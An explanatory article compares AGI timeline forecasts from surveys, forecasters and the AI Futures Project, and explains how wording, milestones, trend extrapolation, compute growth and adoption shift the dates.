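| Lifland, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | The same | 2027 | 50% chance before 2029 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | A target, not a forecast | March 2028 | — |
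| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | None stated | October 2032 | 2033 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | None stated | About 2035 | — |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same | 2098 | 2116 |
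| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 | — |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 | — |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | AI can do nearly all work | None stated | Almost certainly by 2100 | — |

Most of these dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the date as after it.

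### How far the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts has run something close to an experiment on how a question's wording affects forecasts. It asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The table combines AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with dates from Portfolio and from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

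| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so we would expect machines that can do every task to be able to do every occupation too. Yet in the latest survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task. The tasks date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, and eight years of AI progress brought it forward by only 19 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore changed the forecast about three times as much as those eight years did.

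According to the review, the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the occupations question is about when machines "could be built", and the tasks question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". So slow adoption shouldn't account for much of the gap, unless respondents ignored the wording. They may have imagined different kinds of work, such as writing code when they read "task" and nursing when they read "occupation". According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

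The date also depends on how the answers are combined. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Quoting either 2042 or 2098 as the date AI researchers expect would therefore be a mistake. The forecast for even a single survey question is very uncertain. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

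### Events that sound alike

Forecasters who agree about AI can still give different dates if they have different milestones in mind. The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. An "automated coder" could replace a company's software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher also needs what the project calls research taste, or good judgement about which experiments to run. A later milestone is AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work, which doesn't include physical jobs such as plumbing.

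Which of two people forecasts the earlier date can depend on the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did and AI that beats top experts later than Lifland did, but admitted that these views weren't very stable. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a general one about four years later. thezvi notes that people also use "timelines" to mean the time until AI visibly takes control, or until everyone is dead.

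The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a high level of skill but allows a high cost. A system that cost four times as much as the worker it replaced could qualify, though few firms would want to buy it. So even if a forecast of AGI in 2050 were correct, we couldn't infer from it when machines will be doing most paid work.

The institute's median date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's opinions, but quoting 2050 without its condition makes the experts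 sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

### Whether to extend the trend

The institute also asked when an AI model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The experts' median was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The best 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, so it had to double about 2.4 times:

log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4

At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, this would take about ten months, finishing in early 2027. If it took until 2030, the horizon would be doubling only every 18 to 23 months. Yet the same experts expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, so they seem to have expected a sharp slowdown soon afterwards. Medians of separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but this is a big difference. Much of the experts' disagreement with the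 AI Futures Project is therefore about whether a trend they both recognize will continue.

Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is also difficult, because that length depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate on the same kind of task, it predicts a length closer to hours or days.

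Ordinary office work shows a steadier trend. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by the summer of 2025. If this continues, models will succeed 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. That is fast progress, but the study counts work of "minimally sufficient quality" as success, and an employer might not keep someone whose work fell below that standard one time in ten.

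The AI Futures Project tried to avoid the problems with time horizons by extending two other trends, AI companies' revenue and the speed that AI gives to programmers. In the simplest version of its speed method, if AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, and could replace them once that figure reached *U*, the wait is:

wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

*D* is the time it takes for *u* − 1, the gain from AI, to double. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's best guesses were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *D*, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. If *D* is instead 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date becomes November 2027. With *D* still at five months but *u* at 1.04, roughly the lowest figure he thought possible, it becomes spring 2030. So uncertainty about these two inputs moves the date by more than two years.

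Kokotajlo got much the same date from revenue as from time horizons, which made him more confident. But he and his colleagues had guessed many of the inputs themselves, and they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had found it.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

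Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in November mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. They calculate from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

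Their early date doesn't depend on AI speeding up research any further. If research taste kept improving at its recent pace, they calculate that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive between July and the end of 2027. Their full model, which includes further automation, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7 figure. The difference is less than a year because they think AI is already close to that level. For someone who thinks it is far away, the feedback loop could move the date by decades.

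Other forecasters think such a speed-up is unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects.

Forecasts also seem to depend on where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the AI companies. One explanation is that company staff have seen unreleased systems. A Cambridge researcher gives another in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), which is that people who are optimistic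 about current methods are more likely to join those companies. Both are probably true, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes while Anthropic keeps METR's best evidence secret.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra saying some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also wants much more and better evidence. According to the article, even most people who worry about AI takeover think the most extreme risks are a few years away. thezvi had expected something like METR's finding and thinks some forecasters are overreacting to it, although he agrees that they should move their dates earlier.

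### Adoption, money and politics

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't include the time people will take to adopt it, and Narayanan expects its largest effects to take decades. Someone who accepted both Lifland's date and Narayanan's view of adoption could therefore expect that AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and that most other people would keep their jobs past 2050.

The AI Futures Project's current dates also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody slowing the work down. Until August 2026, the group's published explanation suggested that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some members were assuming that there would be none. Its older and newer dates therefore aren't strictly comparable.

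This condition can change the conclusion. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 10% chance if governments, companies or a slump slow the work. If she thinks such a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, her overall forecast is:

0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 42%

She would tell one interviewer that it will probably happen in 2027 and another that it probably won't, and both answers would be honest.

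A shortage of money could also delay these dates. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of slower growth in compute, the delays are longer for harder milestones.

### By about 2030, or much later

Some people think AGI will either come by about 2030 or take much longer, because the present growth in compute can't last. The largest data-centre companies roughly doubled their spending in the past year, to around $800 billion. If they kept doubling every year, they would spend almost $13 trillion in 2030, or roughly a tenth of everything the world produces. They will probably run short of money, electricity or chips well before then.

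Until compute growth slows, each year brings a large increase in compute, and with it an unusually good chance of reaching AGI. Afterwards, the same increase takes much longer. In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project similarly says it expects both compute and human research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining chance of reaching AGI over a long period.

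For example, suppose that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year of the fast period, which starts in 2027, and a 2% chance in each year after it, provided that it hasn't arrived already. After *m* fast years and *n* slow ones:

P(AGI has not arrived) = 0.85^*m* × 0.98^*n*

| Last year of the fast period | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Year in which the chance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
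| 2030 | 48% | 2033 |
| 2029 | 40% | 2040 |
| 2028 | 31% | 2047 |
| No fast period | 8% | 2061 |

If a crash ended the fast period two years early, the chance of AGI by 2030 would fall by 17 percentage points, but the median arrival date would be 14 years later. Two people who disagree only about whether the boom will last until 2028 or 2030 could therefore give medians of 2047 and 2033. Each would probably think the other had a completely different view of AI. They would see how much they agreed if they also compared their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030.

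The size of the effect depends on the assumed 2% yearly chance of AGI after the fast period. If that chance is 5%, ending the fast period in 2028 instead of 2030 moves the median only from 2031 to 2036. A higher figure makes sense if better methods and cheaper chips would keep progress going, or if AI could improve itself without new data centres. A lower figure makes sense if AGI needs ideas that nobody has yet. If several more generations of enormous models failed to reach AGI, that would be some evidence that it does.

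### How earlier forecasts have fared

Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already close to what the experts expected for the end of the year, and to the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours.

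Cotra and Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress in the forecasting models they built before the boom, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong. Their forecasts of company spending and computing prices were close, but they assumed that AI methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was around 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth makes methods about 14 times as efficient, while 200% makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task.

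AI companies' leaders have made the opposite mistake of predicting AGI too early, or at least encouraged others to make it. Barfield quotes Dario Amodei saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The word "could" makes this hard to refute, but readers might reasonably have expected more progress than there has been.

*AI 2027* is the best-known test of a fast forecast. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. His co-authors' medians were later still, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that they saw about a four-in-five chance of slower progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 that 2027 was their single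 most likely year.

The most likely year in a forecast can be much earlier than the median. In the forecast in the first row of the table above, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with a 15% chance, but the median is 2033. People who read its title as a firm prediction were therefore misled, though the forecasters chose that title.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. The project had correctly expected that coding would become heavily automated in early 2026 and that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American ones. But in the scenario China merges its AI companies' projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which didn't happen. The project also overestimated how well AI companies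 would be protected against hackers and disloyal staff, and how much the public would be thinking about AI.

By November, AI was speeding up AI research more than it did at that point in the scenario, and Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was five months ahead on that measure. The August grade covered many measures, so the two results don't conflict. But Lifland and colleagues graded their own scenario both times, and the five-month estimate depends on METR's very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace.

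FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the timeline for *AI 2027* but disagreed with the rest of the team from the start. FutureSearch (2025) says it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected. It also quotes Karpathy, who answered "Actually making it work" when Patel asked him what the bottlenecks were.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later, as the table shows. The figures for early 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

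| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | AI research starts to speed itself up dramatically | 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that has moved by a year or more twice within a year could easily move again, so it would be risky to plan as though the November figure were settled. AI Impacts' tasks date, by contrast, has moved earlier in every survey, which suggests that the researchers surveyed have been slow to learn from AI's progress and that their next date will probably be earlier too.

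### Certain to arrive, but not soon

Someone can be almost sure that AGI will arrive eventually and still not expect it soon. A person who gives it a 2% chance of arriving each year, as in the last row of the worked example, thinks it has a 98% chance of arriving within 200 years but only an 8% chance by the end of 2030. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel hold a similar view, giving AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 but only about 20% by 2039.

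Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate is equally compatible with arrival in 2030 and in 2090. So is the argument they later made with Barnett that nobody can prevent automation, because inevitable automation could still happen slowly. People who share their confidence and expect superintelligence in 2027 need further evidence for that date. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, they will have learned very little about whether it will arrive by 2090.
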